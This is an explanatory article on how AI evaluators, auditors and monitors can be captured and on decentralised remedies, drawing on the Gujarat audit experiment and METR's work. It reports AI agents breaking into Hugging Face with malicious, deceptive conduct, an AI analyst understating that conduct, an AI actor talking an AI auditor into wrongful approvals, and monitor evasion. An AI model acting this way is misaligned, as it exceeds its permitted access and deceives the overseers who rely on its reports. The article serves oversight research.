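# Capture of AI safety infrastructure and decentralised designs against it

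## What AI safety infrastructure is and how it can be captured

AI safety infrastructure is the collection of tests, auditors, monitors, incident records and reporting channels that people use to find out whether AI systems are safe. Fairly few organisations run it, and many of them depend on AI developers or governments for money, access to the systems, or permission to publish what they find. Such an organisation is captured when it serves those who control it instead of the public it exists to protect. Fear of capture has led to proposals that their supporters call decentralised. These vary widely despite the shared label, from assigning auditors at random to paying strangers in digital tokens for testing a model.

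### Who runs the parts

Most testing happens inside the companies that build the models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of companies that build the most capable AI models, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams measure what a model can do, then assess the safeguards around it. Outsiders may confirm the results or add expertise.

Some of those outsiders work for governments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists nine countries and the European Union as members of a network for government testing, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. Others work for private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Both kinds of body are evaluators, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler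 and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had no more access to the systems than an ordinary user.

Unlike an evaluator, an auditor checks a developer's claims and controls against a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues say that such auditing, with deep access to confidential material, did not yet exist for frontier AI, though they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as an early audit at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They propose a system in which private firms and non-profits would do most of the auditing.

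Live monitors watch AI systems after release. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes one, the Loss of Control Observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The observatory collects conversations that users have shared publicly and searches them for signs of scheming or deception by AI systems. Cloud companies and developers hold much of the best evidence in their logs, and they have no duty to share it. Small independent groups keep the best-known incident records, such as the AI Incident Database. Bounty programmes offer to pay outsiders who report faults. The developer of the product usually runs the programme and decides which reports earn money.

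### Capture, incompetence and honest error

The word "capture" comes from the study of regulation, where people use it for almost any decision they dislike. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) proposes a stricter definition, in which capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn, and show that policy shifted away from that interest and that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that an industry benefits from a rule is not enough, because drift, coincidence or a mistake could have the same result. Carpenter and Moss compare someone who alleges capture on that evidence alone to a detective who learns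 that a son quarrelled with his father days before the father's murder, which is reason to suspect the son but not enough to convict him.

The same distinction between failure and capture applies to safety bodies. An evaluator that misses a dangerous ability because it wrote a poor test has failed, but it has not been captured. If it finds the ability but leaves it out of the report because it fears the developer will cancel its access, it has begun to serve the developer. The two reports may look identical to outsiders, so accusations of capture are easy to make and hard to settle.

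The definition needs two adjustments for AI. First, the party in control may be a government, a donor or the owner of a tool, and Carpenter and Moss themselves allow that interests other than industry can capture a regulator. The second, harder adjustment concerns intent, which fits threats and bribes better than it fits an auditor who has come to like the engineers they work alongside. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that capture need not be corrupt. A workable rule is to treat dependence as exposure to capture, and to use the word "capture" only when there is evidence that control changed what the body did.

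Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than without it. They call it strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or entirely replaced. An evaluator that is only weakly captured may therefore still be well worth having.

### Stigler's theory

The economics behind the idea dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries generally acquire their regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* notes that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though it has become associated with him.

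Stigler started from the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Subsidies are the least attractive of these because they draw in newcomers who then share the money, whereas barriers to entry keep newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

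Stigler argued that democracies tolerate this because following policy takes more effort than it is worth to most voters. By his figures, quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 each. No voter would study oil policy for $25, but the refiners had every reason to. A political party also needs votes and resources, and an organised industry can offer both. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones.

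Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to the roads. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railway journeys were long (so that trucks competed with them less) and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana protected the railways more openly, allowing a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. His second test, on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and vets, gave much weaker results, and more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant.

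The theory has held up better as a warning than as a universal law. A later retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Carpenter and Moss object to Stigler's habit of inferring a law's purpose from who gained by it, since every law benefits somebody. Stigler's closing advice has held up better. He thought it was useless to preach to regulators who favoured the railways. Reformers would have to change the regulators' political support and make their rewards independent of their services to the industry.

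The asymmetry Stigler described is acute in frontier AI. A handful of developers care intensely about what an evaluator publishes, while billions of people would bear the harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that fast technical change, concentrated resources and the knowledge gap between companies and officials all make capture more likely, because officials who know they lack expertise turn to the companies that have it.

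### How AI companies influence policy: the Wei study

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with people close to American AI policy about how this influence works in practice. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees were one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and ten people from civil society in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways an industry can sway policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

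Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. It covers both the framing of the whole debate, such as the claim that regulation would let China win an arms race, and smaller choices, such as which measurements count as evidence of safety. Advocacy, meaning lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13 interviews. The capture of academia through research money and computing power came up in ten, and companies' control over what outsiders learn about their systems in nine. The social and technical prestige of AI executives came up in seven, as did the media.

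Most of the experts interviewed worried that AI rules would be too weak or that there would be none. Stigler, by contrast, expected established firms to seek regulation that would keep out rivals, and only three interviews touched on the use of AI policy to affect competition. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers not to conclude from their work that it is.

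The study is directly relevant to safety infrastructure because it covers private regulators, among which Wei and colleagues include auditors, evaluators and standards bodies. Companies can capture these much as they can capture a government agency. One interviewee observed that auditors attend and speak at the same events as people from the industry, and thought this was certain to lead to some indirect influence.

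The interviews are evidence of which channels of influence exist, but only weak evidence of how much those channels affect policy. The sample was small and not random, the table of mechanisms may have prompted some of the answers, and the number of interviews in which a channel came up doesn't measure its effect on policy. The interviews also took place before any of the governments concerned was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, later searched news coverage of large AI events for the same kind of conduct. They counted 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports are better evidence that companies tried to exert influence than that they succeeded.

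### Six levers of control

Influence over a safety body, as opposed to a legislature, tends to run through a few practical dependencies.

- Who pays. Auditors at Enron and Wirecard failed catastrophically, and Brundage and colleagues connect such failures with auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.
- Who chooses the auditor. A company that hires its own auditor, as signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 have agreed to do, can pass over the strict ones.
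- Who grants access. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release because developers let it, and no law obliges them to.
- Who can block publication. A contract may give the developer a right to cut passages from the evaluator's report.
- Where staff come from. An evaluator that borrows engineers from a developer, or hopes to work there next, has reasons to stay on good terms.
- Who owns or commands the body. The governments behind the international testing network have dropped "safety" from its name and turned its work towards the science of measurement.

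None of these proves capture by itself, and they can take less obvious forms. Bollinger and colleagues warn that a group funded by a company through an intermediary foundation still depends indirectly on that company, and that an evaluator running on a developer's donated computers is in a poor position to judge that developer.

An arrangement can weaken one means of capture while strengthening another. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. At Anthropic they would have a right to publish and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, which is far more than most evaluators get. The company could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports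 two objections from people who know auditing. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks that reserving the right to redact exposes the proposal's weakness from the start. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls giving evaluators desks at the company and including them in staff drinks "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The objection about redaction is easier to meet, since a neutral third party could rule on each cut, while a contract could not so easily govern friendships between evaluators and staff.

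### Five meanings of "decentralised"

Designs against capture each go after particular levers, and a design that removes one can leave the others untouched.

Capture through command or ownership is less effective when there are many independent testers. If a government silences its own institute, or an owner shuts a laboratory, the others can keep working. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* argues against the current practice, in which, as the researcher Rumman Chowdhury put it there, "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". But if all the testers need the same developer's permission, that developer can block them all by refusing it.

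Under neutral assignment, somebody other than the audited company picks the auditor, ideally at random, and pays from a common fund. Researchers have tried this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes such a fund for AI, with frontier companies paying in and the Frontier Model Forum getting it started. Evaluators would then not depend on any single client, but they would still depend on the industry unless somebody outside it controlled how the fund spent its money.

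Open code and data are meant to reduce the control that comes from ownership and from the power to block publication. Outsiders who have a copy of a test or monitoring tool can keep running it after its owner loses interest, and can check published results by repeating them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency as the default partly for this reason. Open monitoring, which lets outsiders inspect and repeat its evidence or methods, is based on the same idea.

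Records that anyone can check have a narrower purpose. A transparency log is a public record that people can add to but nobody can secretly alter or delete from. It is meant to stop those who control publication from quietly changing or removing a finding once it becomes awkward. It does not ensure that entries are true or that every finding is entered.

Token networks go furthest because they are meant to address payment, choice and staffing all at once. On Bittensor, for instance, participants earn digital tokens for work that other participants score, so in principle no company hires the testers and no institution employs them. However, influence over the scores depends on who holds the tokens, and the holders may also be a small group.

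### The case for concentration

There are good reasons to concentrate safety work in a few organisations, and the most immediate is that few people can do it. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because auditors cannot assess work that none of them understands. Frontier developers hire from the same pool, at salaries that public bodies and charities struggle to match. Bollinger and colleagues favour distributed monitoring, but they estimate that even one credible international monitoring body would cost about $50 million over its first two or three years. Splitting scarce experts among a dozen organisations could leave each too weak to contradict a developer.

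Some findings are also dangerous to publish. The Canadian institute combines openness by default with selective disclosure. In its summary of that advice, the UK AI Security Institute says evaluators should withhold data on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber hazards, and details of how to break a model's safeguards. Publishing a test can also spoil it if the questions end up in training data. Anyone who knows exactly which signals a monitor looks for can avoid producing them, and in time an AI system might do so too. Bollinger and colleagues therefore publish their general framework but restrict the more detailed detection methods to trusted practitioners. This is a concession from advocates of open participation, because somebody has to decide who is trusted.

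A loose crowd of testers has no leader to answer for its mistakes, so it is also harder to hold accountable than a public institute. When an institute gets something badly wrong, a legislature can summon its head, cut its budget or rewrite its mandate. Private money does not solve this problem. Bollinger and colleagues, who want philanthropy to be the main source of funds, admit that philanthropists answer to no electorate and that most of those who fund AI safety are in the United States.

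*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that a central regulator would face pressure from far more than the technology industry, since schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies all have something to lose from AI. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could keep enough specialists, and they see it as an advantage of private auditing that no single institution holds power over AI oversight. They would still have governments set minimum standards, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" could strip bad auditors of their accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Many auditors would examine developers, but this one body could discipline them all, so a developer that could not influence the auditors individually would have a strong reason to try to influence that body.

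## Who chooses and pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their own auditors comes from a two-year experiment with textile mills and dye works in Gujarat, western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to take both decisions away from about half of the plants. They then measured how honestly the auditors reported and how much the plants polluted.

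### The old system

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat took the state government to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from one of the experiment's funders. The High Court ordered the most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and send its report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

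The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a survey of audit systems in other industries, found this kind of rotation rule in only a minority of cases.

Audit prices suggested that the safeguards weren't working. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

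To check the auditors' readings, Duflo and colleagues had engineering colleges make unannounced visits to some of the plants under the old system and measure the same pollutants at the same spots soon after the auditors had. For particulate matter, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit.

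The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the colleges' readings did not. If plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, or if a captured regulator had set the limit where most plants could meet it, both sets of readings would have clustered there. The auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the colleges found, apparently because writing down a narrow pass cost less than measuring.

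### The reform, step by step

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The old rules still applied to 240 of them. The other 233 got a new system with four parts.

The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, which the plant had to accept. Because the plants could no longer choose a lenient auditor, a reputation for leniency no longer helped auditors get work from them.

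The auditors' pay came from a central pool that the researchers had raised for the study. Each auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant regardless of the findings, enough to cover the work and leave a small margin.

The engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck but not which readings the colleges would repeat. The first year had no specified penalty for doing badly, though an auditor might reasonably have feared losing the work.

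In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The researchers scored each auditor on the gap between its readings and the colleges', measured in standard deviations so that they could average across pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. An auditor could earn the bonus equally well by reporting accurately on clean or dirty plants.

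The parts were meant to support each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could have taken both the higher fee and a bribe. Rechecks would have done little if plants still chose their auditors, because lenient auditors would still have won business. And if auditors had been randomly assigned at the old price, the fee would not have covered their work.

### What changed

False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. But auditors under the new system still put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

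In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that firms reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules. This makes the result more convincing, because it shows that the reform did not simply replace dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, reports this as a 28% fall. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate roughly in half, although Duflo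 and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them were still over the limit. Accurate audits gave these plants the most reason to cut pollution, because the regulator was far more likely to punish large violations. When its inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases. When they found readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70% of cases. If the regulator had ignored the audit reports, more honest auditing might not have made the rivers any cleaner.

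### What the experiment cannot show

The four parts were introduced together, and the sample was too small to test them separately. There is suggestive evidence about accuracy pay and rechecking. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as accuracy pay began, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a college had recently rechecked their work there. Neither finding comes from a randomised comparison, and neither shows the separate effect of random assignment or the central pool, the parts that proposals for neutral assignment in AI mostly borrow.

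The experiment also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges that did the rechecking might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

The problem of the package matters in practice because Gujarat introduced only part of it. The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012 and brought it in across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors, so neither the auditors nor the officials choose, and plants pay a set fee. But as of 2019 the board had not started on-site rechecks. 3ie suggests that the reason might be a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of the existing auditors. Nobody has shown that this reduced version works, and there is reason to doubt that it works as well as the original, because the rechecks were what made a false report risky.

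India has since adopted random selection nationally, under rules issued in August 2025. A critical commentary by two law students, Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, points out that when a government officer's findings conflict with the auditor's, the officer's prevail if there are written reasons and a senior official approves. The rules also don't require anyone to publish the audits. A company that cannot influence its auditor could try to influence government officials instead, and outsiders might never know.

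### How well the result carries over to AI

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms, whereas frontier AI has only a handful of developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised bodies able to evaluate those developers employ perhaps a few hundred people full-time. Random assignment achieves little with so small a pool. An auditor that upsets one developer this year may well be assigned to the same developer again, and if the developers talk to each other, the auditor may have upset all of them. Some evaluators also specialise in a single danger, such as biological weapons, so there may be only one or two suitable candidates.

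Auditors also need time to learn how a large AI company works. Duflo and colleagues expected this difficulty in other industries and suggested assignments longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. That seems sensible, but longer assignments also give auditors more time to become friends with the company's engineers.

The most serious difference is probably that AI evaluators have no simple, standard way to measure safety. The colleges could check an auditor because both used the same equipment and procedures to measure pollutants such as sulphur dioxide. AI evaluators have no agreed thresholds for passing or failing, and Brundage and colleagues report that small differences in method or model version can change a result substantially. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model is inclined to deceive its users, one of them may be protecting the developer,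 or they may just have written different tests. Paying auditors for accuracy could then penalise an honest auditor whose test was better than the rechecker's. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) analysed 104 audits by 25 people, who could be told the right answer afterwards, but it warns that in real use the truth will probably stay unresolved.

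Rechecks could still work for narrower questions. A second team could rerun the same test on a frozen copy of the model, or check the logs to see whether a promised safeguard was switched on. These checks would catch fabricated results, which were the main problem in Gujarat, but not an auditor who chose an easy test.

Gujarat's auditors also had legal backing, since a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. AI evaluators mostly get only the access the developer chooses to give, often for a few weeks at most. Choosing the auditor at random does not help much if the company decides what the auditor sees.

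### When the auditor is an AI model

AI models could relieve the shortage of auditors, and they have no careers to protect or fees to lose. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2026), a post on his blog Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan tested whether an audited AI system could sway them anyway. He makes the comparison with Gujarat himself.

Krishnan built 150 borderline cases involving purchasing decisions, requests for exceptional access, and what to disclose in a model card, the document that describes an AI model's abilities and weaknesses. In each case, one AI model, the actor, had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the written policy. A second model, the auditor, gave a private first verdict. In most versions of the test, the actor could then reply before the auditor gave its final verdict. He counted a failure when the auditor first objected, received no new admissible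 evidence, and approved the decision anyway, with or without caveats.

In one example, the actor wanted to certify a model that had passed its overall test but performed poorly for some small-business customers. The auditor spotted the gap. The actor admitted that the evidence was incomplete but argued that disclosure and later testing would address this.

The auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases when the actor could not reply, but the actor's arguments led it to wrongly approve 12% of cases when replies were allowed. Krishnan then reminded the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish in place of evidence, which cut the rate to 4%. The remaining failures were all in the model-card cases. They were especially common where the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning and address the exact point in doubt.

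These numbers are small. Even if the true failure rate without a reply were also 12%, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing no failures in 25 cases. Every case was also one that the auditor should reject, so an auditor that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The simulation therefore did not measure how often a reply corrects an auditor's mistake, which is the reason for allowing replies. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors in an audit.

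Krishnan considers a rule under which an auditor that has objected to missing evidence may approve only if the actor supplies it, or if the auditor drops the requirement and explains why. He admits that this is very strict, because people often change their minds for good reasons when someone explains the same facts differently. A milder remedy would be to publish the first verdict alongside the last, so that readers could judge whether the actor's reply justified the change.

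### Paying auditors for catches or for vigilance

Even a neutral payer has to decide what to pay auditors for. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses game theory to compare two options. Under "adversarial" incentives, which an earlier version of the paper (2023) called "bounty incentives", the government pays an auditor only when the auditor catches an unsafe company. Under "vigilant" incentives, the government pays every auditor but takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour.

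The model has a government, 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Auditors move first and choose to be high-quality or low-quality. In the main example, a high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. A low-quality auditor never does. Careful work costs the high-quality auditor 1 unit more. The government cannot tell the two types apart in advance, but the companies can.

Each company then chooses to be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when it faces a high-quality auditor. Companies race in pairs to bring a new AI system to market. An unsafe company works faster, but it risks a disaster that wipes out its gains, and an auditor who catches it slows it down. In the main example, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and ends in disaster 60% of the time. Two unsafe companies would together expect to earn only 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 times as much as two safe ones, so both would be better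 off if both were safe. But a safe company will usually lose the race to an unsafe one, so without good auditors both choose to be unsafe.

With a government payment of 1.2 units, the auditor's profit per company comes out as follows.

| Companies' behaviour | Adversarial pay, high-quality auditor | Adversarial pay, low-quality auditor | Vigilant pay, high-quality auditor | Vigilant pay, low-quality auditor |
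|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is high-quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The most important case is the bottom row, where companies can see how good their auditor is and cut corners only when it is poor. Under adversarial pay, a high-quality auditor then never catches anyone and never gets paid. Raising the reward doesn't help, because a good auditor still has no violations to catch. Auditors learn to stop investing in better methods, and the companies go back to being unsafe.

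Vigilant pay rewards the auditor for deterring bad behaviour. In the bottom row, the high-quality auditor keeps its payment and the low-quality one loses it. If low-quality auditors catch nobody, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of careful work, which is 1 unit here. But in the top row, where companies are always safe, a low-quality auditor earns more than a high-quality one. In the simulations, some auditors grow complacent, some companies become unsafe again, and the cycle repeats. A larger payment keeps more auditors careful, but it can also slow down companies whose risks are low enough that society would prefer speed.

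Mixing the two schemes is risky. When a fifth of the money went to rewards for catching violations, the market for good auditing collapsed, but a tenth did little harm. Bova et al. also object that, in practice, adversarial pay gives an auditor with nobody to catch a reason to exaggerate or invent violations. They do not extend this objection to ordinary bug bounties, which companies offer voluntarily and which usually bring no punishment for the faults found.

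The model is much more useful for deciding what to pay auditors for than for studying capture, because it leaves out collusion. Bova et al. acknowledge that a company racing for a very large prize could offer an auditor more than the government does. They think a company would find it harder to win over many private auditors than one regulator, which is plausible if there are many auditors. The benefits of vigilant pay also weakened when they cut the number of AI companies in the model from 50 to 10, and fewer than 10 companies are at the frontier.

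Pay that rewards vigilance also works only if the government finds out what the auditors missed. Otherwise, lazy auditors keep their money. The government therefore needs officials who understand the newest AI systems and can investigate them independently of both the companies and the auditors. In the Gujarat experiment, engineering colleges did the independent checking, and the state had still not put this part into practice four years after adopting the reform.

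## An evaluator that needs the developers' permission: METR

The researchers in Gujarat made auditors financially independent of their clients by paying them from a central pool. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, has tried to achieve the same independence by refusing all money from the industry. But it can do little of its most important work unless developers give it access, and three episodes in 2026 showed how much influence developers still have as a result.

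### What METR does and who pays for it

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It tries to find out whether the companies building these agents are on track to lose control of them. It began as part of the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, and split off at the end of 2023. At first it mostly measured what agents could do on a computer. More recently it has also studied whether agents might do things nobody intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain such behaviour.

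METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, shows the range of this work. In 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release and reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. Another later did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, a small AI safety laboratory. Both exercises found new weaknesses. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. Its reviews of company risk reports have since brought it much closer to that role.

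Donations pay for nearly all of this. The donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also gets some government money, through a grant from the UK AI Security Institute and a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

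METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She said the money mattered because METR's main constraint was hiring, and AI companies were offering researchers ever higher pay.

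The companies still give METR free use of their models. METR acknowledges that the amount is significant and that it relies on this access for evaluations, research and engineering.

### What donations cannot buy

METR could probably do without free use of AI. It estimated that its August 2026 investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of AI at list prices, less than 1% of what it had just raised. But METR also wants to study models before release, the records of what agents do inside a company, and the training that shaped them, and no developer sells access to those.

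METR also needs the company's staff to explain which logs matter and why a number changed. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, because auditors primarily need access to people.

No law requires any of this. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, argues that METR has dealt with its dependence on money but not on access, and that an evaluator in this position may fear losing the next invitation if its findings are critical.

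Developers have good reason to be careful about whom they let in, because an evaluator that holds several rivals' secrets is an obvious target. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to some publicly available models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Cooperation can also go smoothly. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk of AI agents inside the companies getting out of control. In the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

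### The August investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Soon afterwards METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thought investigators should mainly ask what "motives" had driven the agents and how training and deployment had produced those motives. METR wanted independent researchers to run the investigation, or at least review it.

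OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood in on narrower terms. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of the opening of their report, names the team as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI did not pay them, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

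OpenAI also decided which events the investigators would examine. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July. Readers on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, pointed out that the agents' activity began before this period and continued after it. One reader complained that OpenAI had limited the team to seven questions, which left out how and why the behaviour arose and whether it was part of a wider pattern. If so, the terms excluded half of what METR had called central a month earlier.

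The investigators could not run experiments on the model most responsible for the incident. OpenAI told them that it had locked its own researchers out of that model too. With little time and a huge volume of records to read, they relied on other OpenAI models, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. This caused at least one serious error. An AI analyst wrote up an episode without making clear that the agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst, assigned to recheck the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators found no specific evidence that either analyst had misled them on purpose.

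OpenAI could redact METR and Redwood's report before publication. METR and Redwood stated that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They published the 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page account (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

The strongest critic in the LessWrong discussion thought nobody should call such a report independent, since OpenAI could edit it, end the arrangement or leave METR out of the next investigation. The critic praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Others noted that OpenAI had planned for only two days and twice invited the team back when the data proved inadequate, which is hard to reconcile with a simple cover-up.

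The redactions seem to have mattered less than the limits on the investigation's scope. A company that can keep investigators from examining a subject does not need to redact findings it fears. METR disclosed the limits, so careful readers could allow for them, but they could not learn what a longer investigation would have found.

### The November assessment at Anthropic

METR had far more time at Anthropic. In October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", as Amodei had promised in September. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the material would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the material on the public's behalf and publish their evidence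 and reasoning.

From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic again supplied free use of its models.

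METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The estimate drew on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

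Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. That might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less closely tuned to such tests than its rivals'. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%.

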